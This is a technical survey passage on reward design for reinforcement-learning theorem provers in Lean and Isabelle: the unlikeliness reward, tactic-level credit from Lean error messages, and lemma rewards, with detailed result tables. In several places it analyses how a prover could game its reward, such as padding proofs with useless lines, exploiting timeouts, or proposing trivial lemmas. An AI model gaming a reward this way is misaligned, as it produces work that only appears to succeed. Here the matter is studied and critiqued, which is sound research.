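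Under this account, it is unclear whether averaging by token or by attempt would suit Leanabell-Prover-V2 better. Its attempts vary widely in length, which is a reason to average by token. But a failed first proof leads to a second try, so failed attempts are probably longer on average, which is a reason to average by attempt.

So when a run with a dense reward becomes unstable, the averaging rule may be the cause rather than the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends checking the rule if responses grow longer while accuracy stays flat, because averaging by token can encourage length whether or not the answers are correct. A bonus based on the number of tactics could also change the length of proofs, so a fair test would need to try the bonus under both averaging rules.

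## Extra reward for unlikely correct proofs

The Leanabell bonuses favored particular styles of proof. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) instead gave extra reward to the correct proofs the model was least likely to write. The aim was to fix a side effect of the binary reward, which made the prover more reliable on theorems it could already prove but worse at finding even one proof of some harder theorems.

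### More reliable but less varied

He and colleagues started from the supervised version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which DeepSeek had also trained further with a binary reward. They used GRPO with 32 attempts at each of about 9,600 theorems. Most came from Lean Workbook, a large set of problems translated automatically into Lean, and an earlier prover had already solved them in a search that used a great deal of compute. The team tested mainly on 200 similar theorems kept out of training, because miniF2F-test gave inconsistent results at this scale.

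Binary training clearly raised pass@k for k from 1 to 16. The gain shrank at higher k, and with several hundred attempts the trained model proved fewer theorems than the model it started from. He and colleagues plot these results without listing the values, but *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures for a replication with the same starting model and a similar set of theorems. Binary training raised pass@1 from 55.3% to 70.0% and lowered pass@256 from 86.5% to 81.0%, a loss of 11 theorems out of 200. The two models' pass@k curves crossed at about 16 attempts.

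Kruszewski and colleagues also tracked theorems by difficulty. The starting model proved 45 theorems in some, but fewer than 20%, of its attempts. After binary training, the model proved 18 of these in at least 80% of attempts, but failed to prove 21 others in the same number of attempts as before. This breakdown implies a larger overall loss than the pass@256 scores do, so it may come from a different run or set of samples. On one theorem, the trained model wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts.

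### Why rare proofs lose out

To find the cause, He and colleagues took the first 800 training theorems and ranked the attempts at each one by how likely the starting model was to write them. They then checked which correct proofs had become more likely by the end of training. Proofs that were already likely had usually become even more likely, while the least likely ones almost never had, a pattern they call rank bias.

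GRPO gives every correct attempt in a group the same advantage, but likely proofs get more reinforcement overall because they appear more often. Suppose a theorem has two proofs, and the model has a 20% chance of writing the first in any attempt and a 1% chance of writing the second. A group of 32 attempts will contain about six copies of the common proof, and only 27.5% of groups will contain the rare one. Over many groups, the common proof gets about 20 times as much reinforcement as the rare one. As the common proof becomes more likely, other outputs must become less likely, and if these include the rare proof, it will appear in even fewer groups. He and colleagues suspect that the optimizer, the procedure that turns advantages into changes to the model, adds a bias of its own.

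A simulation by Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, suggests that this loss is hard to reverse. They gave a simple model two sets of correct answers with equal rewards. In 832 of 900 runs, one set became so unlikely within 1,000 steps that a group would contain, on average, less than one answer from it. Only 2.6% of those runs recovered in the next 200 steps. In a related test, the two sets' probabilities generally diverged faster when the groups were smaller.

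Losing a rare proof does no harm on a theorem that also has a common one. It probably hurts on other theorems, where the unusual approach may be the only one that works. Those theorems also matter most for pass@k at large k, which barely changes when a model becomes more reliable on theorems it can already usually prove.

### A discount for likely proofs

The unlikeliness reward gives a likely correct proof slightly less than an unlikely one:

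reward = R × (1 − β × (G − rank) ÷ G)

R is the binary reward, G is the number of attempts in the group, and β sets the strength of the discount. Rank 1 is the attempt the current model was most likely to write, and rank G is the least likely. The paper is inconsistent about whether ranks start at 0 or 1, but this makes little difference in a group of 32. He and colleagues set β to 0.25, so a correct proof scores between about 0.76 and 1.

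Here is a group of four attempts with two correct proofs, one common and one rare:

| Attempt | Rank | Binary reward | Advantage | Unlikeliness reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct proof | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Failed proof | 2 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.99 |
| Failed proof | 3 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.99 |
| Rare correct proof | 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.19 |

Training still reinforces both correct proofs, but now reinforces the rare one about 50% more. This bonus changes which proofs the model learns, though failed proofs still score 0 however unusual they are.

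He and colleagues skip groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, so that no update is based on likelihood alone. They conclude that the binary reward still decides whether training encourages or discourages each attempt, which is true of most groups but not of those in which nearly every attempt succeeds. Suppose 31 of 32 attempts are correct and the failure is the least likely attempt. The mean reward is then 0.85, and the 12 correct proofs with the highest likelihood score below it, so training discourages them. This could make the model somewhat less reliable on easy theorems.

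The model could also learn to exploit the reward by making correct proofs unusual in trivial ways, such as adding lines that do nothing. Longer proofs have some advantage because every extra token makes the exact text less likely. But a trick stops being unlikely once the model has learned it, which limits the gain.

### Testing the bonus and extra passes

As another remedy, the team kept the binary reward but made several optimization passes over each batch of proofs instead of one. GRPO limits how much it changes the probability of any one attempt on a given batch. The first pass may bring the common proofs to that limit, so later passes act mostly on the rare ones.

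To compare the runs, He and colleagues counted how many training theorems each model proved in its 32 attempts. The model saw each theorem only once, so it had not yet learned from a theorem when it tried to prove it. Most of the runs also used a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model:

| Training | Drift penalty | Passes per batch | Theorems proved, of 9,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | | 7,707 |
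| Binary reward | 0.02 | 1 | 7,860 |
| Binary reward | 0.10 | 2 | 8,008 |
| Binary reward | 0.10 | 3 | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 0.10 | 1 | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 0.10 | 2 | 8,065 |

The fairest comparison in this table is between the two runs with two passes, which differ only in the reward. The run with the unlikeliness reward proved 57 more theorems, a gain of 0.6 percentage points. The gap between the two single-pass runs is larger, at 163 theorems, but those runs also differ in the drift penalty.

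On the 200 test theorems, the unlikeliness reward substantially raised pass@k at large k but slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. Extra passes with the binary reward also helped. A control run combined the binary reward and a single pass with the stronger drift penalty. This prevented the decline at large k but barely improved on the starting model, so the penalty alone does not explain the benefit of the unlikeliness reward.

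Extra passes slow training. Writing and checking a batch of proofs takes about 120 seconds, and each pass adds about 70, so going from one pass to three makes a training step nearly three quarters longer. Training also became unstable at four passes. He and colleagues therefore prefer the unlikeliness reward, which needs no extra passes. Even with one pass, they had found training unstable at DeepSeek's published learning rate and cut the rate to a fifth.

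In most runs, the number of distinct proofs fell steadily during training. With the unlikeliness reward and two passes, it fell at first and then recovered, perhaps because proofs that had become dominant started to lose reward. Counting distinct proofs can exaggerate variety, since two proofs may differ only in trivial details, so Kruszewski and colleagues measured the variety of tactics instead. The starting model's variety was equivalent to about 17 equally common tactics. This fell to about 5 after binary training and 8 with the unlikeliness reward, so the reward prevented only part of the loss.

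### The best reward depends on the number of attempts

The replication shows how much the ranking of rewards can depend on k:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| Binary reward, no drift penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| Binary reward, strong drift penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| Unlikeliness reward | 67.7% | 86.0% |

Of the four rewards, the plain binary reward gives the best results when the prover gets one attempt per theorem and the worst when it gets 256. With 256 attempts, a prover trained with the unlikeliness reward proves ten more theorems than one trained with the binary reward.

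Suppose, for example, that model A proves one theorem in 70% of attempts and never proves a second, while model B proves the first in 50% of attempts and the second in 2%. At pass@1, A averages 35% and B averages 26%. B overtakes A at four attempts, and at 256 attempts B almost always proves both theorems while A proves only one.

However, the runs in the replication differ in more than the reward. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* lists groups of 32 attempts for the unlikeliness run and groups of 4 for each of the two binary runs. Li and colleagues' simulation suggests that larger groups would preserve more variety by themselves. The unlikeliness run also had a small drift penalty.

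Chance also affects these scores. Kruszewski and colleagues tested their own training method, which aims to keep the starting model's mix of correct proofs, at many settings, and two nearly identical ones scored 86.0% and 81.5% at pass@256. The decline under the plain binary reward is still probably real, since two other algorithms trained with the same reward and no drift penalty scored 81.0% and 81.5%.

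The crossing point can come well after 16 attempts. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a test outside Lean in which a model trained with GRPO led its starting model by 9.5 points at pass@1 and 0.7 points at pass@2,048, then trailed it by 1.4 points at pass@3,072.

He and colleagues also trained a final model on 11,000 harder theorems, using the unlikeliness reward and two passes, and compared it with DeepSeek's own model:

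| Test | Starting model | DeepSeek's binary reward | Unlikeliness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 test theorems, pass@32 | 78.3% | 84.8% | 84.3% |
| 200 test theorems, pass@128 | 83.1% | 87.5% | 88.8% |
| miniF2F-test, pass@32 | 47.1% | 49.2% | 48.8% |
| miniF2F-test, pass@128 | 49.2% | 51.2% | 50.6% |

On the 200 test theorems, the order again reverses as k grows, although the differences are small. On miniF2F-test, DeepSeek's model is slightly ahead at both values of k. DeepSeek's model also beats the starting model at pass@128 on both tests, so binary training does not always reduce how many theorems a model can prove in 128 attempts. DeepSeek has not released its training theorems, so it may have trained on some of the 200.

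*Leanabell-Prover-V2* compared its bonuses only at pass@32. A bonus that made no difference with 32 attempts could still have helped or hurt with one attempt or several hundred.

### Weaker results outside Lean

The unlikeliness reward has done worse on mathematics in ordinary language. Li and colleagues trained two small Qwen models and averaged their scores over six benchmarks:

| Training | 0.5B model, pass@1 | 0.5B model, pass@8 | 1.5B model, pass@1 | 1.5B model, pass@8 |
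|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.9% | 44.2% | 36.7% | 59.9% |
| Binary reward | 24.8% | 45.4% | 37.9% | 60.2% |
| Unlikeliness reward | 16.4% | 40.9% | 23.8% | 56.5% |

The unlikeliness reward left both models worse than before training. These tests stop at 8 attempts, so they would not detect a benefit at large k, but the losses at pass@1 are much larger than the small drop He and colleagues found in Lean. Gai and colleagues also found that the unlikeliness reward did worse than their own method on mathematics questions and on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Both teams were promoting rival methods, which they may have tuned more carefully.

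The difference may arise because Lean checks the whole proof, so even an unusual proof that passes is valid, while the usual reward for ordinary mathematics checks only the final answer. An unlikely solution with the right answer may contain bad reasoning and a lucky guess, and the unlikeliness reward would then reinforce the bad reasoning.

Another explanation, from Gai and colleagues, is that variety helps most when a problem has many different solutions. They tested a bonus for varied output that applied to both right and wrong answers. It raised pass@8 by 3.4% on Countdown, where they counted an average of 15.7 correct solutions per problem, and lowered it by 6.0% on mathematics questions, where they counted 3.7. They argue that such a bonus should apply only to correct answers, because variety among wrong answers makes a model less accurate.

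## Tactic-level rewards from Lean's error messages

The Leanabell bonuses and the unlikeliness reward only rank verified proofs against each other. Kim and Yun also distinguish the steps of failed proofs, using the error messages Lean already produces when it checks them. They trained two provers both with this method and with the ordinary binary reward, which makes their paper the most direct published test of a dense reward in Lean. The denser reward did better in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the eighth, with gains of at most 1.4 percentage points. But one of their control runs suggests that the gain on miniF2F-test did not come from telling good steps from bad ones.

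### Scoring each tactic

Every tactic in a verified proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and those from the error onward score −0.1.

Take the earlier theorem that x = w, with the hypotheses h₁ (x = y), h₂ (y = z) and h₃ (z = w). A model might write this failed proof:

```
apply Eq.trans h₁    -- valid: −0.05
apply Eq.trans h₃    -- first error: −0.1
assumption           -- after the error: −0.1
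```

The second line fails because the goal is now y = w, and h₃ is not an equation that starts with y. The third line scores −0.1 regardless of what Lean reports about it. If a proof instead stops after two valid tactics with a goal still open, both tactics score −0.05 because neither caused an error.

Kim and Yun justify the first-error rule by arguing that, because a language model writes from left to right, everything after an error builds on an invalid beginning and cannot be valid reasoning. The rule is too strict for some Lean proofs, because parts of a proof can be independent. If a model has to prove "A and B", gets A wrong and then proves B correctly, every step of its argument for B scores −0.1.

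The next problem is how to turn a score for a tactic into a signal for tokens, the word fragments that the model writes one at a time. The method puts the whole tactic credit on the tactic's first token, which is usually part of its name, such as `apply` or `have`. That is where the model decides how to proceed, and the rest of the line mostly fills in the details. The advantage of a token is then:

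- first token of a tactic: outcome advantage + tactic score − success rate of the group
- any other token: outcome advantage

The outcome advantage is the usual GRPO advantage with a binary reward. Subtracting the success rate penalizes a failed tactic more on an easy theorem than on a hard one.

### When one attempt in four succeeds

Kim and Yun sampled four attempts at each theorem. If one succeeds, the success rate is 0.25 and the standard deviation of the binary rewards is 0.433. The outcome advantage is therefore 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. Adding the tactic credit gives these advantages on first tokens:

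| Position of the tactic | Outcome advantage | Tactic credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the verified proof | 1.73 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 | 2.48 |
| In a failed proof, before the first error | −0.58 | −0.05 − 0.25 = −0.30 | −0.88 |
| In a failed proof, from the first error onward | −0.58 | −0.10 − 0.25 = −0.35 | −0.93 |

The tactic credit changes these advantages a lot, but very little of the change depends on where the error was. A valid step in a failed proof gets an advantage of −0.88 and an invalid one gets −0.93, so training discourages them almost equally.

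Most of the credit simply repeats the binary verdict. If s is the standard deviation of the group's binary rewards, the formulas rearrange to:

- verified proof: (1 + s) × outcome advantage
- failed proof: (1 + s) × outcome advantage − 0.05 or 0.1

When one attempt in four succeeds, the method makes the binary signal on the first tokens of tactics 43% stronger, then subtracts a small penalty from the failures. So the experiment both makes the reward denser and enlarges the update on tactic names, even in successful proofs. A developer could get the larger update without any information about individual tactics. Setting both penalties to 0 would test the effect of the larger update alone, but the published runs do not include that setting.

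First tokens are also a small part of a proof. Suppose the successful attempt has 10 tactics of 20 tokens each. The outcome advantages add up to 346 over its 200 tokens, and the tactic credit adds only 7.5. This comparison probably understates the tactic credit's effect, because the model was already almost certain to write many of the other tokens, and reinforcing those changes little.

### When all four attempts fail

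With a binary reward, a group of four failed attempts contributes nothing to training. With tactic-level rewards, the group's success rate of 0 means that each tactic's first token gets the tactic's own score as its advantage, which is −0.05 before the first error and −0.1 from the error onward. The method therefore penalizes every tactic in the group, but it penalizes the valid ones half as much as the rest.

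Small groups make this situation common. A model with a 10% success rate fails every attempt in a group of four 66% of the time, but in a group of 32 only 3% of the time. The dense signal can therefore help more with groups of four than with the larger groups that most prover teams use.

The signal is weak, though. In the illustration with 10 tactics, a failed attempt's penalties total between −0.5 and −1, while the total reward for the successful proof in the previous example is more than 350. A theorem the model never proves now affects training, but much less than one it sometimes proves.

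In Kim and Yun's method, no step in a failed proof gets a positive advantage, so the model cannot earn reward by writing true statements that lead nowhere. Other, less cautious designs do reward steps in failed proofs. *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving* (2025) gives a positive reward for any tactic that Lean can apply and a negative one for invalid tactics, and adds a term for the remaining goals. For reasoning in ordinary language, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, reward the correct beginning of a failed solution and penalize only what follows the first error. They report better results than a sparse reward at both pass@1 and pass@k.

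Penalties can have side effects of their own. Making the attempted tactics less likely makes everything else more likely, including tactics the model has not tried. It also includes ending the proof, because the token that ends a proof does not start a tactic. When all four attempts fail, the options at any point in the proof compare as follows:

| Next move | Advantage of its first token |
|---|---|
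| End the proof | 0 |
| Write a valid tactic | −0.05 |
| Write an invalid tactic | −0.10 |

Training could therefore push the model towards shorter failed proofs. It could also favor a few long tactics over many short ones, because each tactic gets one penalty regardless of its length. A harmless step is still penalized less than a risky one that fails, which could make the model slightly too cautious on hard theorems.

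Timeouts create a similar loophole. If Lean takes more than 15 seconds to check an attempt, the attempt counts as a failure, but all its tactics score 0 instead of −0.05 or −0.1. So when every attempt fails, a wrong proof gets a penalty but one that is too slow to check doesn't. The difference is small and the model never gains from a timeout, but scoring timeouts at −0.1 would be safer.

### The training runs

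The first model was STP-Lean, a 7B prover that Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma trained by having a model invent conjectures and try to prove them. The second was the supervised version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. It wrote poor proofs during reinforcement learning, so Kim and Yun first fine-tuned it on 500,000 examples from the STP dataset. That step raised its pass@32 on miniF2F-test from 46.2% to 54.9%, a far larger gain than any reward produced later.

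For reinforcement learning, they randomly sampled 10,000 of the STP dataset's 3.26 million proofs. They trained only adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to a model whose original parameters stay fixed. Each run took less than a day on four graphics cards. The models wrote Lean code without any reasoning in ordinary language and could use at most 1,024 tokens per proof.

This is a small experiment on fairly old models. Kim and Yun presented a version of it in 2025, before it appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. The small scale let them do many control runs. All the runs used the same training samples, number of attempts and time limit, so this comparison isolates the effect of the reward much better than comparisons between whole provers do.

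The dense reward adds almost no cost. Lean has to check every proof anyway, and sorting its error messages takes little extra time.

### Pass rates

Kim and Yun compared each starting model with two trained versions. One used only the binary reward and the other combined it with the tactic credit. The figure after each ± is a standard deviation:

| Model and test | Before training | Binary reward | Combined reward | Gain over binary |
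|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP, miniF2F-test, pass@32 | 55.9% ± 0.2 | 55.7% ± 1.0 | 57.1% ± 0.8 | 1.4 |
| STP, miniF2F-test, pass@64 | 56.7% ± 0.2 | 57.9% ± 0.5 | 59.2% ± 0.5 | 1.3 |
| STP, ProofNet-test, pass@32 | 17.2% ± 0 | 17.4% ± 0.6 | 18.6% ± 0.3 | 1.2 |
| STP, ProofNet-test, pass@64 | 19.1% ± 0.4 | 19.0% ± 0.3 | 19.0% ± 0.3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, miniF2F-test, pass@32 | 54.9% ± 0.7 | 55.3% ± 0.4 | 56.3% ± 0.6 | 1.0 |
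| DeepSeek, miniF2F-test, pass@64 | 57.2% ± 0.2 | 57.4% ± 0.4 | 57.8% ± 0.4 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek, ProofNet-test, pass@32 | 16.8% ± 0.3 | 16.8% ± 0.8 | 17.6% ± 0.8 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek, ProofNet-test, pass@64 | 17.7% ± 0 | 17.6% ± 0.8 | 18.5% ± 0.3 | 0.9 |

The gains average about 0.9 points. Counted in theorems, they range from zero to a little over three, so chance could explain much of the gain in any single row. The consistent direction of the gains is more encouraging than their size, but the eight rows are not independent because they come from only two pairs of trained models.

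Binary training did very little here, leaving four of the eight scores the same or slightly lower and raising only one by more than half a point. The dense reward therefore beat a weak version of binary training. Binary training had a much larger effect in the replication of He and colleagues' experiment. A longer run, larger groups or updates to the whole model might have increased the effects of both rewards and changed the gap between them.

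Kim and Yun also trained each model with the tactic credit alone, without the outcome advantage. At pass@64, the STP model scored 56.8% ± 0.6 on miniF2F-test and 17.9% ± 0.8 on ProofNet-test, about a point below binary training on both. The DeepSeek model did better relative to the other rewards, scoring 57.8% ± 1.0 on miniF2F-test, which tied with the combined reward, and 17.6% ± 0.3 on ProofNet-test, which tied with the binary one. At pass@32, the STP model scored 55.6% on miniF2F-test and 18.3% ± 0 on ProofNet-test, and the DeepSeek model scored 16.8% ± 0.8 on ProofNet-test.

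Kim and Yun attribute the weaker results to the lack of a global objective when tactic credit is used alone. But every tactic in a verified proof scores 1, so the final verification result still affected training in these runs. They did lack any signal on the tokens after the first one in each tactic. It is a little surprising that training on tactic names alone came so close to training on whole proofs.

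### Which parts of the reward matter

The control runs on the STP model change one part of the method at a time:

| Version | miniF2F-test, pass@32 | miniF2F-test, pass@64 | ProofNet-test, pass@32 | ProofNet-test, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward only | 55.7% ± 1.0 | 57.9% ± 0.5 | 17.4% ± 0.6 | 19.0% ± 0.3 |
| Full method (−0.05 and −0.1) | 57.1% ± 0.8 | 59.2% ± 0.5 | 18.6% ± 0.3 | 19.0% ± 0.3 |
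| Equal penalties (−0.1 and −0.1) | 57.7% ± 0.2 | 58.7% ± 0.8 | 17.6% ± 0.6 | 18.1% ± 0.6 |
| Wider gap (−0.05 and −0.5) | 57.0% ± 0.4 | 59.2% ± 0.5 | 17.6% ± 0.3 | 18.6% ± 0.8 |
| No first-error rule | 56.4% ± 0.9 | 58.2% ± 0.7 | 17.4% ± 0.3 | 18.3% ± 0.3 |
| Success rate not subtracted | 56.7% ± 0.2 | 57.4% ± 0.7 | 17.9% ± 0.3 | 18.3% ± 0.5 |
| Credit on all tokens | 56.3% ± 0.6 | 57.8% ± 0.7 | 18.1% ± 0.8 | 18.1% ± 0.8 |
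| Credit on last token | 56.7% ± 0.9 | 57.5% ± 0.6 | 17.2% ± 0 | 17.7% ± 0.5 |
| Credit on first and high-entropy tokens | 56.4% ± 0.2 | 57.1% ± 0.5 | 17.9% ± 0.8 | 18.5% ± 0.3 |
| Returns | 55.3% ± 0.4 | 57.5% ± 0.2 | 18.1% ± 0.3 | 18.6% ± 0.3 |

The most informative run gives every tactic in a failed proof the same penalty, so Lean's error messages no longer affect the reward. On miniF2F-test, this version beat binary training by 2.0 points at pass@32 and 0.8 at pass@64, an average of 1.4. The full method's average gain was almost the same, at 1.35. The improvement on miniF2F-test therefore seems to come from the stronger binary signal on tactic names, the blanket penalty on failures, or both, rather than from information about which step went wrong.

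The ProofNet-test results suggest the opposite. The STP model trained with equal penalties did slightly better than the one trained with binary rewards at pass@32, but 0.9 points worse at pass@64. The full method beat the equal-penalty version by about a point at both budgets. This is the best evidence in the paper that Lean's step-level information helps, but a point on ProofNet-test is only about two theorems.

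A wider gap between the two penalties should help if the benefit comes from distinguishing valid steps from invalid ones. But raising the larger penalty to 0.5 left the miniF2F-test scores almost unchanged and lowered both ProofNet-test scores. This result is hard to interpret because the change also made the overall penalty on failures much larger. Kim and Yun acknowledge as a limitation that the best scores vary somewhat between models and datasets.

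Removing the first-error rule lowered all four scores by 0.7 to 1.2 points. Without the rule, tactics after the first error can get the milder penalty if Lean reports no errors in them. Removing the distinction altogether did no clear harm on miniF2F-test, so a misleading distinction may be worse than having no distinction.

Subtracting the group's success rate also seems to help. Without it, the tactics of a verified proof get an extra 1 however easy the theorem is. When all four attempts succeed, the full method gives no signal, but the version without the subtraction still reinforces every tactic name.

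The choice of which token to credit had effects of a similar size. Spreading the credit over all the tokens of a tactic did worse than the full method, although it makes the total tactic credit many times larger. Putting the credit on the last token lowered the ProofNet-test score by more than a point at both budgets. Another version credited the first token and also the 10% of tokens within the tactic where the model's predictions were least certain, but this did not help either.

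Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with its "return", which is its own reward plus the rewards of all later steps. A plain sum like this suits tactic scores poorly. In the failed three-line proof above, the return is −0.25 for the valid first tactic, −0.2 for the invalid second one and −0.1 for the third, so the only valid tactic gets the heaviest penalty. In a verified proof, the first of 20 tactics would get 20, while the first of 3 would get 3. Kim and Yun say that correcting for such differences in scale would need an extra model to estimate the expected reward. They also liken their own scores to potential-based shaping, a kind of extra reward that under certain assumptions does not change which behavior is best, but they offer this only as an interpretation, without a guarantee.

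They also tested different time limits. A five-second limit gave the worst results because Lean could not finish checking many simple proofs, and 15 seconds gave the best results overall. Limits of 10 or 15 seconds sometimes did better than 30, perhaps because a tighter limit favors short, direct proofs.

### Is training more stable?

Kim and Yun say that the combined reward makes training more stable, and their training curves give this some support. With the binary reward alone, the share of verified proofs rose slowly and then levelled off. Progress stopped early with tactic credit alone, but the rewards continued to rise when both were used.

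However, the higher curve does not show that training was more stable. The binary runs did not collapse, and none of their final scores was more than 0.2 points below the starting model's. The spreads are also similar, averaging about 0.6 points for the binary reward and 0.5 for the combined one. They probably come from sampling proofs repeatedly from one trained model, because the starting models have them too. If so, they don't measure how much the result would vary between training runs.

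The paper's clearest claim of instability is about the run with returns. Even that run finished close to binary training on miniF2F-test and beat it by 0.7 points on ProofNet-test at pass@32. The paper reports nothing like the collapse that the Leanabell team saw when it changed how it averaged the loss.

The combined reward also lowered the model's entropy more than either reward did alone. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Kim and Yun interpret the larger drop as the model becoming more decisive. They argue that it had not collapsed onto a few outputs, because the average length of its proofs stayed about the same.

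Stable length is weak evidence of variety, since a model that writes the same proof every time also has a stable length. Low entropy is a concern because He and colleagues found that binary training can make a prover lose some of its rarer proofs. In three of the four pairs of rows in the results table, the combined reward's lead shrank between 32 and 64 attempts. On ProofNet-test, the STP model's lead disappeared. The differences are too small to establish a trend, but they make it risky to assume that the advantage would last at several hundred attempts. The paper has no results at pass@1 or above pass@64.

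### Valid tactics that lead nowhere

Kim and Yun give an example of valid tactics that do not help, from a failed attempt at the first problem of the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem concerns a function f from integers to integers that satisfies

f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all integers a and b

The task is to show that f is either always 0 or has the form f(z) = 2z + c. The trained model substituted nine pairs of small numbers for a and b, such as 0 and 1, and simplified the results. It then called `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic. This caused the first error, because `omega` cannot handle an unknown function.

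All nine substitutions are correct, but they use only the values 0, 1 and 2, while the theorem is about every integer. A better approach keeps b general. Setting a = 0 gives f(0) + 2f(b) = f(f(b)). Replacing a with 1 and b with b − 1 gives f(2) + 2f(b − 1) = f(f(b)). Comparing the two equations shows that f(b) − f(b − 1) is the same for every b, so f is linear. A checker that tests only whether each step is valid barely distinguishes these substitutions from the model's.

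Kim and Yun say that their method penalizes only the failing `omega` call here, but their formula gives −0.05 to each of the 14 tactics before `omega` and −0.1 to `omega` itself. Under either account, the method cannot distinguish the earlier steps from the opening of a promising proof. The first-error rule also gives −0.1 to everything after `omega`, including the model's attempt at the converse, whether or not that part was sound. Scoring how useful a step is would require some estimate of how close the proof is to completion.

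The model gained nothing from the useless steps in this example and may have written similar ones before training, so this is not reward exploitation. Kim and Yun did not measure exploitation, and it can't be inferred from their tactic-reward curve, because the tactic reward also rises when the model proves more theorems. A direct test would compare only failed proofs before and after training, measuring their length, the number of valid but unnecessary tactics and the frequency of timeouts. The stable average length is mildly reassuring, but it combines successes and failures, so longer proofs in one group could offset shorter ones in the other.

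Kim and Yun compare two successful proofs by the trained STP model with failed attempts by the starting model. In one, a problem from the 1960 Olympiad, the starting model uses a single call to `nlinarith` to get an upper bound on x, and the call fails. The trained model instead assumes that x is above the bound and derives a contradiction. In the other, about complex numbers, the trained model first rewrites the absolute values in a more convenient form. Kim and Yun call these examples anecdotal, and neither includes the model trained with a binary reward, so they can't show what the tactic credit added.

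The starting model's failed Olympiad proof also ends with nine redundant calls to `assumption`. This kind of padding was present before any dense reward, so a test for exploitation would have to measure how much more of it training added.

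## Credit for proved lemmas and checked steps

Kim and Yun's method never gives a positive score to a step in a failed proof. An earlier system for Isabelle, another proof assistant, gave credit for a lemma the model proved even if it failed to prove the theorem. This helped on theorems similar to the training data but not on miniF2F. PRoSFI, a 2026 method for logic puzzles, uses a formal tool to check every step of an argument. It had little effect on accuracy but made the reasoning much sounder.

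### Rewarding lemmas in Isabelle

Dong, Mahankali and Ma (2024), in *Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically*, trained a 7B model that can state a lemma in the middle of a proof, use it immediately and prove it separately. The lemma's proof can introduce further lemmas, so a complete proof forms a tree with the original theorem at the root.

A proof in this tree is locally correct if Isabelle accepts it while assuming its lemmas. It is globally correct if the model has proved the lemmas too. Every globally correct proof gets a reward of 1, even if the theorem above it remains unproved. Suppose the model correctly derives a theorem from lemmas A and B but proves only B. A binary reward for the whole proof would be 0, but here the proof of B still earns 1.

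The weight that each proof receives in training is more complicated:

weight = γ^h × V(lemma 1) × … × V(lemma k), or 0 if the proof is not locally correct

V is a second model's estimate of the chance that the prover can prove a lemma, h is the length of the proof, and γ is slightly below 1, which favors short proofs. If V is 0.3 for lemma A and 0.9 for lemma B, the unfinished proof of the theorem gets a weight of 0.27, the product of the two, before the length penalty. The prover therefore also gets some credit for a promising plan, and this credit depends on a learned estimate as well as on Isabelle's checks.

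The team tested on two sets from the Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP), a large library of Isabelle proofs. AFP test has about 4,300 theorems from entries not used in training, and AFP 2023 has about 2,000 from files submitted after the base model's knowledge cutoff. The model did not get the lemmas that people had written for these theorems. In a preliminary test, withholding them lowered pass@4 from 39.7% to 35.7%, which gives a rough idea of how much good lemmas can help.

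| Training | AFP test, pass@16 | AFP 2023, pass@16 | miniF2F validation, pass@64 | miniF2F-test, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no lemmas | 43.4% | 39.4% | 46.3% | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, no lemmas | 42.4% | 37.7% | 40.6% | 38.9% |
| Fine-tuning with lemmas | 40.8% | 36.5% | 44.7% | 39.3% |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with lemmas | 45.5% | 39.5% | 41.4% | 39.3% |

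The lemma method proved 3.1 percentage points more of the AFP test set (about 130 theorems) and 1.8 points more of AFP 2023 than reinforcement learning without lemmas. But the strongest model without lemmas was trained without reinforcement learning, and the lemma method beat it by only 2.1 points on the AFP test set and 0.1 points (about two theorems) on AFP 2023. The lemma method did worse on both miniF2F sets.

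After fine-tuning to write lemmas, the model scored 2.6 points lower on the AFP test set than after fine-tuning without them. More than half of the later 4.7-point gain only made up for this loss.

Dong and colleagues found that the model proposed no meaningful lemmas on miniF2F and suggested that such problems rarely need them. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's later success with planned lemmas on the same benchmark makes this explanation less convincing.

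The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit, because the baseline could not propose lemmas during training or testing. A cleaner comparison would let both models propose lemmas, but give one of them credit only when it proved the original theorem. The model also did worse after 15 rounds of training than after 10, although every checkpoint the team tested beat the fine-tuned model that training started from.

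### Easy and irrelevant lemmas

A model that earns credit for lemmas could look for lemmas that are easy to prove. Take a theorem from the AFP about adding an element x to a set A. The size of the set stays the same if x is already in A and otherwise increases by one. Here are two possible lemmas:

- **Useful:** if x is not in A, adding x increases the size by one.
- **Trivial:** A is a subset of the set formed by adding x to A.

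The trained model proposed the first lemma and a matching one for the case where x is already in A. The second example is invented and shows an easy lemma that doesn't help.

Dong and colleagues used two filters. If a lemma directly implied the theorem, for instance by restating it, they discarded the whole example. If a proof still worked without any references to a lemma, they deleted that lemma from the proof. The second filter would remove the trivial lemma here and keep the useful one.

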